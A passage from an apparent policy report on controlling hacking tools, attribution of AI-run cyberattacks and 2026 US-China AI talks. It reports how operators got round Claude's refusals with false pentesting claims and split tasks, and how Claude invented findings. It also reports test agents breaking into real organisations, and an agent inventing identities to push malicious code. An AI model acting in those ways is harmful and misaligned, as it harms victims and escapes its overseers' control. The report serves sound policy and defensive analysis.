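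Almost a decade after the revision, companies told Bromley and Brockmann that they were still unsure how the controls applied to some routine work (*Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, 2026). One example is writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to test a client's defences without anyone then reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

The American rule, which took effect in early 2022, lets companies sell to most countries without a licence, except to governments and some private customers in countries that the US government distrusts. The permission does not apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation.

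### Whether sales fell

Nobody seems to have measured whether the controls reduced sales. The trade is secretive, and there is no count of sales from before 2013 to compare with later years, whereas there was such a count for Chinese hacking around 2015.

The indirect evidence suggests a small effect. The American bureau expected its rule to have a minimal impact. In 2020, companies exported about $39 million of goods in the existing product categories that the rule amended, and less than $2 million of that went to countries where the new exception would not apply. The European Union's "catch-all" control lets officials demand a licence for unlisted surveillance products, but Bromley and Brockmann found no report that any member state had ever used it. They also cite reports of companies exporting phone and computer data-extraction tools without a licence because the tools fell just outside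 the list's technical descriptions.

The controls have hurt some sellers. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which then had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which was already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But a customer who loses one supplier can try another, so these cases are weak evidence about total sales.

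A licence requirement also does not stop an export if the government grants the licence. Israel applies the Wassenaar dual-use list under its own law, and its defence ministry approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

Some hacking businesses hardly export anything. If a customer pays a company to break into a rival's email, the company may send the customer only the stolen messages, so nothing on an export control list crosses a border. A company can also keep its software on its own servers and let a foreign customer operate it through a browser. Bromley and Brockmann report that governments disagree about whether this kind of access counts as an export.

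### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to tackle the wider market in hacking tools and services. Officials involved have said it concentrates on spyware, hackers for hire, and the sale of software flaws and exploits. According to the French foreign ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), 45 states and international organisations attended its second conference, in Paris in April 2025. The ministry announced that governments there agreed on a code of practice, which 21 of them initially supported. By March 2026 Bromley and Brockmann listed 27 supporters, including the United States. Israel, where NSO Group is based, was not among them, nor were Russia, China and India.

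*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, is voluntary. Under the code, governments that license exports should consider whether the buyer might use a tool for repression, and should approve sales only to a specific user for a lawful purpose. Unlike the Wassenaar lists, the code also covers governments as customers. They should consider excluding irresponsible companies from public contracts, limit their use of the tools to lawful purposes, and discourage former government hackers from selling their skills to irresponsible clients. They should also set up a process for deciding what to do with the software flaws they discover.

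The rules for customers may matter most, because governments are the main buyers of advanced spyware and can stop buying it on their own. But many of the code's provisions only commit a government to "exploring opportunities", and the code provides no inspections or reports that would let other states check its conduct. The code also leaves supporters free to build tools for their own armed forces, so Britain and the United States can keep their military hackers and still comply.

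### How states check limits on missiles

A real limit on hacking tools would need verification. The usual model is the set of methods that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, developed to verify limits on nuclear weapons. These methods reinforce each other.

Verifying nuclear arms treaties starts with counting, because the treaties set numerical limits. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers with their locations, updated it regularly, and sent notices when they moved. Inspectors then visited bases at short notice to check the list against what was there. Satellites covered the rest of the country, and the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, a promise that goes back to the 1972 agreements. To cheat,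 a government had to falsify its list, fool the inspectors and hide its weapons from satellites.

Even physical objects can be hard to tell apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much like it from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from the warheads.

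According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the methods used in past treaties worked for large objects such as missiles and bombers but would not be enough to monitor the warheads themselves. Inspectors cannot examine a warhead closely without learning how to build one.

Under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, international inspectors measure the nuclear material at declared sites and compare it with the owner's accounts, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains. This works because uranium is scarce and heavy, and missing kilograms create a mismatch between the measurements and the accounts.

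### Why these methods fail for code

Counting weapons doesn't work for code because anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost. An army that destroys a missile in front of inspectors has one fewer, but if it deletes an exploit, an officer may still have a copy on a memory stick at home. The number of copies hardly matters anyway, since one is enough to attack every computer with the flaw it exploits.

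Inspection fails because code is easy to hide and hard to classify. Encrypted data can look like unused disk space, so an inspector could search every machine on a base and still miss a hacking tool. An inspector who found one would have to work out its purpose. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report weak points, and these testers use many of the same programs as criminals and soldiers. No measurement comparable to the neutron counts used in nuclear inspections can distinguish a defender's copy from an attacker's.

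Exchanging lists of exploits fails because an exploit for a secret flaw stops working once the other side learns of the flaw and repairs it. A missile, by contrast, still works after the other side learns where it is. A government that declared its exploits honestly would therefore be giving them up. The other government could also use the exploits against third countries until the repairs were complete.

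The satellites used to verify arms agreements have no real counterpart for code. The nearest equivalent would be for each side to spy on the other's networks from within. A promise not to interfere with this monitoring would require a government to let foreign spies keep their access to its military computers.

Wassenaar members trace trade in dual-use goods, but tracing is much less effective for software. A seller can send a program abroad in seconds, and officials who find a transfer still have to establish whether the buyer wanted it for defence.

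### Reinhold's proposals

The most detailed attempt to get around these problems is *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), a dissertation by the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Reinhold reaches much the same conclusion about counting, locating and tracing. He thinks measurement is the most promising method, because activity on computer networks leaves physical and digital traces even if the tools stay hidden.

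Inspectors could track some of these traces from outside a military hacking centre, including its electricity supply, cooling, network capacity and staff numbers, which are hard to disguise. Mandiant, the company that traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit, used growing network capacity as one of its clues. Reinhold admits that such figures are rough and cannot show what the hackers are doing on a given day. Inspectors could use them to detect that a government was building a large new centre, but not to determine whether its staff would attack networks or defend them.

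His second proposal would help a government show that it did not carry out an attack. Its military and intelligence networks would record every connection that passes through their gateways, the machines that link them to the outside. The records would contain the addresses of sender and recipient, the time and the amount of data, but not the content, and nobody could alter them afterwards. Suppose an attack on India seems to come from a computer in Malaysia, and India suspects Pakistan. India would ask Malaysia who had connected to that computer, then ask Pakistan for its records from the same hours. If those showed no matching connections to the Malaysian computer or to the Indian target, Pakistan would have evidence to support its denial.

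The records would prove less if Pakistan had used volunteers working from home, because Reinhold limits the system to state networks to keep it from becoming a tool for spying on citizens. Russia could have directed a group like Hitcore by phone and still produced clean records from every GRU building. A government could also leave out a gateway or delete incriminating entries. It would risk being caught if the attacked country's records showed a connection missing from its own, but attackers can usually avoid this by going through intermediaries. Honest records carry a different risk, since the ones that clear Pakistan of attacking India might reveal that it was hacking someone else. States that hack a lot therefore have the least reason to join, although their neighbours suspect them most often.

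The third proposal, ExTRUST, which Reinhold designed with four colleagues, would let governments reduce their stocks of secret software flaws without revealing them. It is based on the idea that a flaw is less useful to a government if a rival also knows about it, since the rival has probably protected its own systems. Both would then be better off if the manufacturer fixed it. Secret flaws are also dangerous because the tools that exploit them can leak. An American exploit called EternalBlue leaked in 2017, and the makers of NotPetya used it to spread their malware.

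Under ExTRUST, each government would describe its flaws in a standard form, naming the product, the type of weakness and the faulty function in the code. The designers first tried putting scrambled descriptions in a shared database. But there are few enough possible descriptions that a government could scramble them all and find its rivals' entries by looking for matches. So the designers switched to a cryptographic method in which the participants' computers jointly calculate which flaws appear on more than one list. Each government learns only which of its own flaws someone else also holds. The designers estimated that a comparison would take about 49 minutes for five governments with up to 1,000 flaws each, and about eight hours for fifteen.

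ExTRUST cannot show that a government has entered all its flaws, and a match does not oblige anyone to report the flaw. A government could also enter a guess to find out whether a rival knew of a particular flaw. The system may also find few matches. Reinhold cites a RAND study which estimated that, over a year, other people publicly disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile. Two intelligence agencies searching the same products might have a larger share of flaws in common, but nobody outside the agencies knows.

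| Proposal | What it would measure | Who would have to consent | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of facilities | Electricity, cooling, network capacity, staff | The government that owns the site | Spread the work over ordinary offices |
| Gateway records | Connections to and from military and intelligence networks | The accused government, and any country whose computers the attacker used | Use proxies or unrecorded connections |
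| ExTRUST | Which secret flaws two or more governments hold | Every participating government | Leave flaws out, or enter guesses |

Reinhold also suggests that neutral inspectors could examine gateways on site, as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants. That would make the records more credible, but states would have to let foreigners into some of their most secret buildings. All these ideas are still designs or estimates, and no government is known to have adopted any of them.

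### Limits on possession and limits on use

Most of these difficulties come from trying to limit the tools a government has. A promise about what it does is easier to check in one respect, because the evidence is in the victims' own networks, as it was with Chinese commercial hacking. Reinhold notes that only the use of a tool shows whether it is offensive, and says his gateway records could support a treaty against attacking certain critical infrastructure.

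Chemical weapons show how verifying a ban on use differs from verifying a ban on possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not their possession, and many states kept stocks to retaliate. The Protocol had no inspectors, but a gas attack was hard to conceal from its victims. The 1993 convention, which also bans possession, needed a large inspection system.

The other agreements on hacking in recent years have also limited how it is used. The United States and China ruled out hacking for a commercial purpose, and Joe Biden's list of sectors would have ruled out certain targets. The model ceasefire clause above rules out certain results. Even the American export rule partly depends on use, since a company loses its general permission to sell if it has reason to expect its product will be used for an illegal break-in.

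A government can comply with a limit on use until the day it attacks, while keeping every exploit it has and maintaining hidden access to the other side's power grid. Attacks would also still be hard to attribute. But a possession limit that nobody can check would give worse protection, because a government that obeyed it would disarm while its rivals could secretly keep their tools.

### AI models that both find and exploit flaws

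A single copy of an AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them and help attackers exploit them. A ban on possessing such models would take them away from the companies that maintain the world's software, which need them to keep up with attackers who use them.

A government that gave up its stockpile of exploits could also use such a model to look for new ones. If several governments run similar models on the same software, they will probably find more flaws in common, which would give ExTRUST more matches and make each secret flaw less valuable, since someone else might report it at any time. Both effects are plausible, but there is no public measurement of either.

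The Wassenaar entries fit AI models poorly because they cover products "specially designed" to generate or control intrusion software. A general model that writes business letters and computer programs, and can also write good exploits, probably does not meet that test. A version trained to break into networks might. The Pall Mall code says AI is likely to make hacking tools more available and "more difficult to monitor and regulate", but it proposes no separate rule for models.

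How a customer gets the model also matters. If the model stays on a provider's computers and customers send it requests, governments face the same disagreement about exports as they do over spyware run from a server. But the provider can refuse requests, and its records could provide evidence, independent of both armies, of whether a limit on use was kept. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so no provider has such records. Under the American rules, software that its maker has published is not subject to export control.

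China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 make similar distinctions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or key infrastructure. Exporting restricted technologies would require a licence. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 15 November and that a final list would follow.

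AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's proposed controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

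The draft would do little to keep foreigners from gaining hacking ability, although the commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. A foreign hacker could still send requests to a Chinese model or use one already available for download. The prohibitions on models and agents depend on the training data and on whom an agent serves, so they would not cover a model that learned to hack from public code. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology from rivals.

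The exemption for published models is hard to avoid, because no government can recall files that people worldwide have already copied. A government would have to restrict a dangerous open-weight model before its first release. China's simplified licensing might let officials do this, if they tested models for hacking ability before approving them. Other countries would have to trust China's reported results unless it let them run the tests too.

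## AI-run intrusions and the problem of naming who is behind them

A limit on how governments use hacking tools has little effect unless someone can find out who used them. Finding out was slow even before AI models could break into networks. In 2026 state hackers and criminals began to share AI tools, and some AI agents broke into companies without anyone telling them to.

### How investigators identify a hacker

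Attribution starts in the victim's network, where investigators collect the traces an intruder left and look for them in other cases. One kind of trace is infrastructure, meaning the servers, internet addresses and hijacked devices the intruder used. Setting these up takes time and money, so groups have tended to reuse them, and an address that appears in two break-ins suggests the same people were behind both. This clue is weaker for a group like Volt Typhoon, which throws away a chain of devices after about four hours.

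Similarities between tools can also link cases. In 2018 researchers at ESET, a Slovak security company, found that a backdoor belonging to the group behind NotPetya closely resembled the one in Industroyer, the malware that cut off part of Kyiv's electricity in 2016.

Human operators also have habits. Mandiant's 2013 report on Unit 61398 found that the hackers used IP addresses in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese in 97% of the 1,905 logins to their own servers that Mandiant counted. A year later, FireEye found that a group now known to be part of the GRU had built almost 90% of its malware between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time.

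A careful attacker can fake most of this. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put a block of data in their malware that matched the software of a North Korean group. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the block did not fit the rest of the file, which showed that it was forged. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with the attack.

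Intelligence agencies can gather evidence that is harder to fake by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and breaking into the hackers' own computers. In January 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence service had got inside the network of a Russian group called Cozy Bear in 2014 and had watched its members through a security camera. This is often the best evidence available, but publishing it would show the hackers how to shut the spies out, so ceasefire monitors would usually have to trust the accuser without seeing it.

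### How long it has taken

The April 2026 ceasefire between the United States and Iran was originally meant to last two weeks. The table shows how long governments took to make a formal accusation in five well-known cases.

| Operation | Date | Formal accusation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping of computers at Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | United States blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 |
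| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| Flooding of Ukrainian bank websites | 15 February 2022 | United States blames Russia, 18 February 2022 | 3 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | EU, Britain and the United States blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 |
| Albanian government network | 15 July 2022 | Albania blames Iran, 7 September 2022 | 54 |

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked the American satellite company Viasat, wiping customers' modems in Ukraine and across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines as a result.

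If each of these operations had come on the first day of a two-week truce, only the accusation over the bank websites would have come before the truce ended. Albania's accusation would have come 40 days after it ended. The Kherson truce lasted less than six days, so even a quick investigation would probably have finished after it was over.

Some governments knew who was responsible long before they said so publicly. *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded by November 2017 that the GRU was behind NotPetya, three months before the public accusation. In *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Derek Ray, an American officer who plans cyber operations, argues that Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran can all identify who is hacking them and mostly chose to stay silent in their recent wars. He offers no evidence about particular cases, and the argument does not fit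 Ukraine, which has often accused Russia in public. But he is right that naming an attacker is partly a political choice, and a government in a truce may prefer not to do so.

Governments can also accuse someone too soon. In the first week after the Olympic attack, a forged clue would have supported an accusation against North Korea.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed that someone was using the model to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed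 that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

Claude's training makes it refuse to help with attacks, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. They also split the operation into small technical jobs that looked harmless individually. Their software passed these jobs to several copies of Claude at once and kept track of the results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary ones that anybody can download.

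People picked the targets. Claude then examined each network, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. A person approved the break-in and, later, the use of stolen passwords to get into other systems. Claude copied and sorted the data it reached, and a person decided what to keep. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company inferred this from the speed, number and pattern of the requests, and does not explain exactly what it counted. Its report gives working times for two stages. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database, and the operators spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore accounted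 for between 86 and 99% of the working time in these stages.

Claude's share of the decisions was much smaller. The operators chose whom to attack, when to break in and which files to take. If they worked for a Chinese intelligence service, China directed the campaign in the ordinary legal sense, and the amount of hands-on work Claude did doesn't change China's responsibility.

Claude was also unreliable at hacking. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

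### What the model provider could see, and what it published

Anthropic could see the plan behind the campaign because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, whereas a hacked company has to guess the intruder's plan from the traffic it receives. Anthropic's records included the operators' cover stories and instructions, their approvals of the next step, and Claude's notes on each network, which listed systems, stolen passwords and stolen data. Anthropic used these records to map the campaign over ten days, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims.

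Records like these could be very useful in a dispute over a truce because they would show who chose a target and whether the damage was deliberate, which network traces rarely do. But the records have gaps, since Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not what the other teams did after the handover.

The published report gives much less detail than Anthropic's records must contain. It calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored but gives no basis for either claim. It does not name the victims or list the addresses and files that other companies could search for in their own networks. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without evidence that others could verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also criticized the lack of technical details. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement,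 which first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says thousands of requests, often several per second.

China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, saying that tracing cyberattacks is complicated and accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking operations, is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" group.

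Somebody almost certainly ran an espionage campaign through Claude. Anthropic observed it directly, and few companies would falsely report that their own product was used to break into government agencies. Anthropic may well be right to link the campaign to the Chinese state too, but outsiders have to take that on trust. Beijing can easily dismiss the claim because Anthropic is an American company that competes with Chinese ones. A provider could address this by showing its records to a neutral expert in confidence. The United States and China have been discussing, among other things, whether AI companies could share such records with foreign counterparts.

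### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, many hackers no longer needed to deceive Claude. They could download a program that connects an AI model of their choice to ordinary security-testing tools, and give it a goal in plain words. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert emailed to subscribers on 1 December, lists Artex, Cairn and three others. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators, but the alert names no attackers.

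According to CISA, the frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as human hackers, but faster and against more targets. In Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, Adam Meyers of the American security company CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while a hacker using Artex can exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks of this type in September and 126 in October, before the month was quite over.

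Artex appeared in July 2026. Greig's *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reports that the Chinese researcher who wrote it took the code down in October, but other developers had already copied it, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a version. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used the tool. In Microsoft's naming system, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state groups, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two have provisional names beginning with "Storm", which Microsoft gives to groups it has not finished identifying, though it has tied one of the two, Storm-0940, to the Chinese government. Criminals also use Artex.

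Two CrowdStrike reports show how little the AI-driven tool ARTEX reveals about its user. On 7 October, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described the theft of data from South Korean financial institutions by an unidentified attacker. On 29 October, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributed the use of the same tool to a group that the company links to China.

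In the second case CrowdStrike had some luck. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda ARTEX AI Campaign* (2026), the computer from which the group ran Artex was intermittently open to the internet, which exposed the group's target files and let CrowdStrike recover transcripts of the AI agents' work. The activity began on 17 October, and CrowdStrike named a culprit within twelve days, fast enough for a two-week truce. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had confirmed the findings.

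Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and the offices of a European president and prime minister, in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had confirmed a compromise, or had moderately good evidence of one, at about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the hackers inside the networks of nine organisations. A ministry that wanted to complain about a breach would have a much stronger case if it were one of the nine.

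CrowdStrike had no equivalent of Anthropic's records for the whole campaign. Vapor Panda used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, along with another commercial model. If the group ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines, no provider has a log of what the model was told to do. If it used DeepSeek's online service, the log is in China. The other model's provider may have records of part of the campaign. Without the group's mistake, investigators would have had only what they could see in the victims' networks.

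### Clues that AI weakens

Artex does not hide its activity by default. It sends many kinds of requests in a short time, and retries or moves on faster than any person could. Greig reports that Microsoft considers this behaviour the most reliable sign of the tool, because hackers can easily change their addresses and other identifying details. So AI can make a breach easier to notice, at least when attackers keep the default settings. But the behaviour identifies only the program, and would look much the same whether a Chinese ministry or a teenager had started it.

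Investigators also learn less from working hours and typing habits when an AI agent does the typing, because it doesn't take breaks. The person who approves each step still keeps some kind of schedule. A model provider could see that schedule in its records, but a victim would see only the agent's traffic, which can continue for hours after the person stops working.

A difficult operation also used to point to a state, because few others had the people and money for it. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a second Anthropic report, from September 2026, whose cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who were mass-producing exploits. An investigator who found the students' exploits without knowing their origin might easily have blamed an intelligence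 service. The FBI warns that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

Large campaigns have also become cheap, so investigators can no longer rule out a suspect simply because it is poor. Meyers told Kapko that hackers with Artex can spread an attack across 200 targets at very little cost.

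The fact that hackers used AI is even less help in identifying them. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, a senior analyst at Google, says it is safe to assume that all hacking groups now use it in some way.

Attackers who share methods are hard to tell apart even when they don't use AI. In early November 2026, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators at dozens of European supermarkets in one night and spoiled the food. French blood banks were also affected. In *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, Sabin (2026) found no clear evidence that AI was involved. A former FBI official called Russia "a reasonable first suspect", and Russian-aligned hackers had claimed attacks on European refrigeration systems before. But American investigators suspected Iran of tampering with freezers on military bases that summer, and some people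 saw Iranian links in Europe too. Either government could therefore have been behind the attack, or possibly a criminal copying one of them.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker a clue becomes when others start using the same tool. Suppose an attack cuts off a city's electricity nine days into a truce. Before examining the tools, investigators think it equally likely that the other party or somebody else did it. They then find traces of an attack framework that they estimate the other party uses in 60% of its operations and everybody else uses in 5% of theirs.

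If the other party carried out 50 of 100 such attacks and somebody else carried out the other 50, the framework would turn up in 30 of the party's attacks and in an average of 2.5 of the others. The party would be responsible for 30 of the 32.5 attacks with these traces, so the investigators can be 92% confident that it carried out this one.

Now suppose that copies of the framework have spread, and everybody else uses it in 40% of their operations.

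| | Others use it 5% of the time | Others use it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Party's attacks that show the framework | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Others' attacks that show it | 2.5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Chance that the party did it | 30 ÷ 32.5 = 92% | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |

Confidence in the attribution has dropped from 92% to 60%, although the party has not changed its behaviour and the traces in the power company's network are identical.

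The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Starting from even odds, or 1 to 1, a clue multiplies the odds by how many times more often the suspect produces it than others do. That is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 in the first case and 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 in the second. Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92%, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are 60%. A further clue that is twice as common in the party's operations, such as a familiar type of target, would raise 1.5 to 3, or 75%. Getting back to 92% would take three such clues, all independent of each other. If a rival copied both the party's tool and its choice of targets to frame the party, the two clues should count as one.

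The result also depends on the starting odds. In a war that attracts volunteers and criminals from around the world, investigators might begin by giving the other party only a one in five chance of being responsible. Under the framework, evidence that is rare among other possible attackers would raise that chance to 75%, while common evidence would raise it to only 27%.

Nobody has published real percentages for Artex, but the second case is probably closer to the truth, because state groups from two countries and an unknown number of criminals use Artex. Even 92% may be too low to justify resuming a war, since about one accusation in thirteen would be wrong.

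### Attacks that nobody ordered

The calculation assumes that some person or government is behind the attack, which was not always true in 2026. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for people. Several of these agents broke into real organisations while their makers were testing them.

In May a Google model that was supposed to attack a fictional company breached three real ones. Google confirmed this to the BBC only in September (Gibson, 2026, *Google agents attack outside companies*). In July an OpenAI agent in a security test got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some internal datasets and several passwords or similar credentials (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). The software engineer Aleinikov (2026) writes in *Rogue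 AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)* that agents also broke into three websites, one of them an Australian government service, and that OpenAI and Australia's prime minister both confirmed it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed an incident of its own in August. During a test, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing online identities and using them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

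This is the most interesting case legally, because the institute is part of the British government. The United States is not normally responsible for what a private company's agent does by accident. But a state is responsible for its own organs even when officials exceed their orders, and it would be odd if it could avoid responsibility by saying that its software had exceeded its orders. The International Law Commission wrote that rule with human officials in mind, and no court seems to have applied it to an AI agent.

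An accident of this type could do real damage during a truce. Suppose that in April 2026 an American laboratory's test agent had accidentally entered the network of an Iranian water company. Iranian engineers would have seen a fast, skilled intrusion from American servers a few days after the bombing stopped. The laboratory's records could have shown that the agent's instructions named an invented target. But within days, the laboratory would have had to notice the intrusion and tell its government, which would have had to convince Tehran. Google took about four months to confirm its breaches in public. Washington and Moscow set up their hotlines in 2013 for this kind of misunderstanding. If Iran has joined the UN directory of contacts, it would at least give an American official somebody in Tehran to call.

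The opposite danger is that a government could order an intrusion and then blame a runaway agent. Records of the agent's instructions would usually show whether the intrusion was deliberate. In the 2025 campaign, for example, anyone who could see the operators' approvals would have known that the break-ins were no accident. But a government running an open-weight model on its own computers would have the only copy of those records, and could withhold or alter them.

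In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CISA and the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A ceasefire could go further and require each side to tell the other within a day if one of its AI agents, or one belonging to a company on its territory, gets into the other's networks.

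### AI on the investigators' side

Investigators have the same models as intruders. Anthropic used Claude "extensively" to analyze the enormous amount of data from the 2025 campaign. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in July and reconstructed it largely with its own AI. These are the companies' own accounts. Both describe working out what the intruder did, which is only the first step in identifying the intruder. It is often the slowest technical step, though, because somebody has to read the logs of every machine the intruder touched.

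AI agents also leave evidence that human hackers rarely do. A person may keep the plan of an operation in their head, but an agent writes down what it has found and what it will try next so that it or another agent can continue. Claude kept such notes for GTG-1002, and CrowdStrike obtained Vapor Panda's transcripts. Anyone who seizes an attacker's server or holds a provider's records may now find a written account of the operation.

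This helps only if the evidence survives. Attacks with these frameworks sometimes disable security software. CISA advises organisations to copy their logs to a separate, protected system and to practise preserving disks and memory after an incident. A truce could require power companies and hospitals on both sides to follow this advice, which would cost them little and reveal nothing to the enemy until an incident needed investigating.

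The attackers' speed is a harder problem. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several of the break-ins Microsoft attributed to Storm-0940, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after their first attempt. Companies that investigate break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100% more in a month than a year earlier. Even if each investigation is quicker, a power company that suspects a breach of a truce may have to wait for its investigation to start.

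AI does less to shorten the delays after the technical work. A government still has to decide which secret sources it can risk revealing and persuade its allies to join the accusation. With NotPetya, those steps took about three of the eight months between the attack and the public accusation.

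## The 2026 talks between the United States and China on AI-directed cyberattacks

Governments could avoid some of that delay by telling each other about an incident before anyone makes an accusation. The United States and China discussed such an arrangement in 2026 and agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has publicly explained how it would work.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

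The two governments had held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington put the National Security Council and the State Department in charge and wanted to manage risks, while Beijing seemed to value the talks more as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

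Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An agenda emerged only in September, from anonymous sources. Reuters reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Nikkei reported that curbing such attacks topped the American list, according to Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026).

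On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, writes that Bessent presented the proposal as a line of communication and nothing like a treaty. Chinese state media listed AI among the meeting's subjects but did not mention the proposal.

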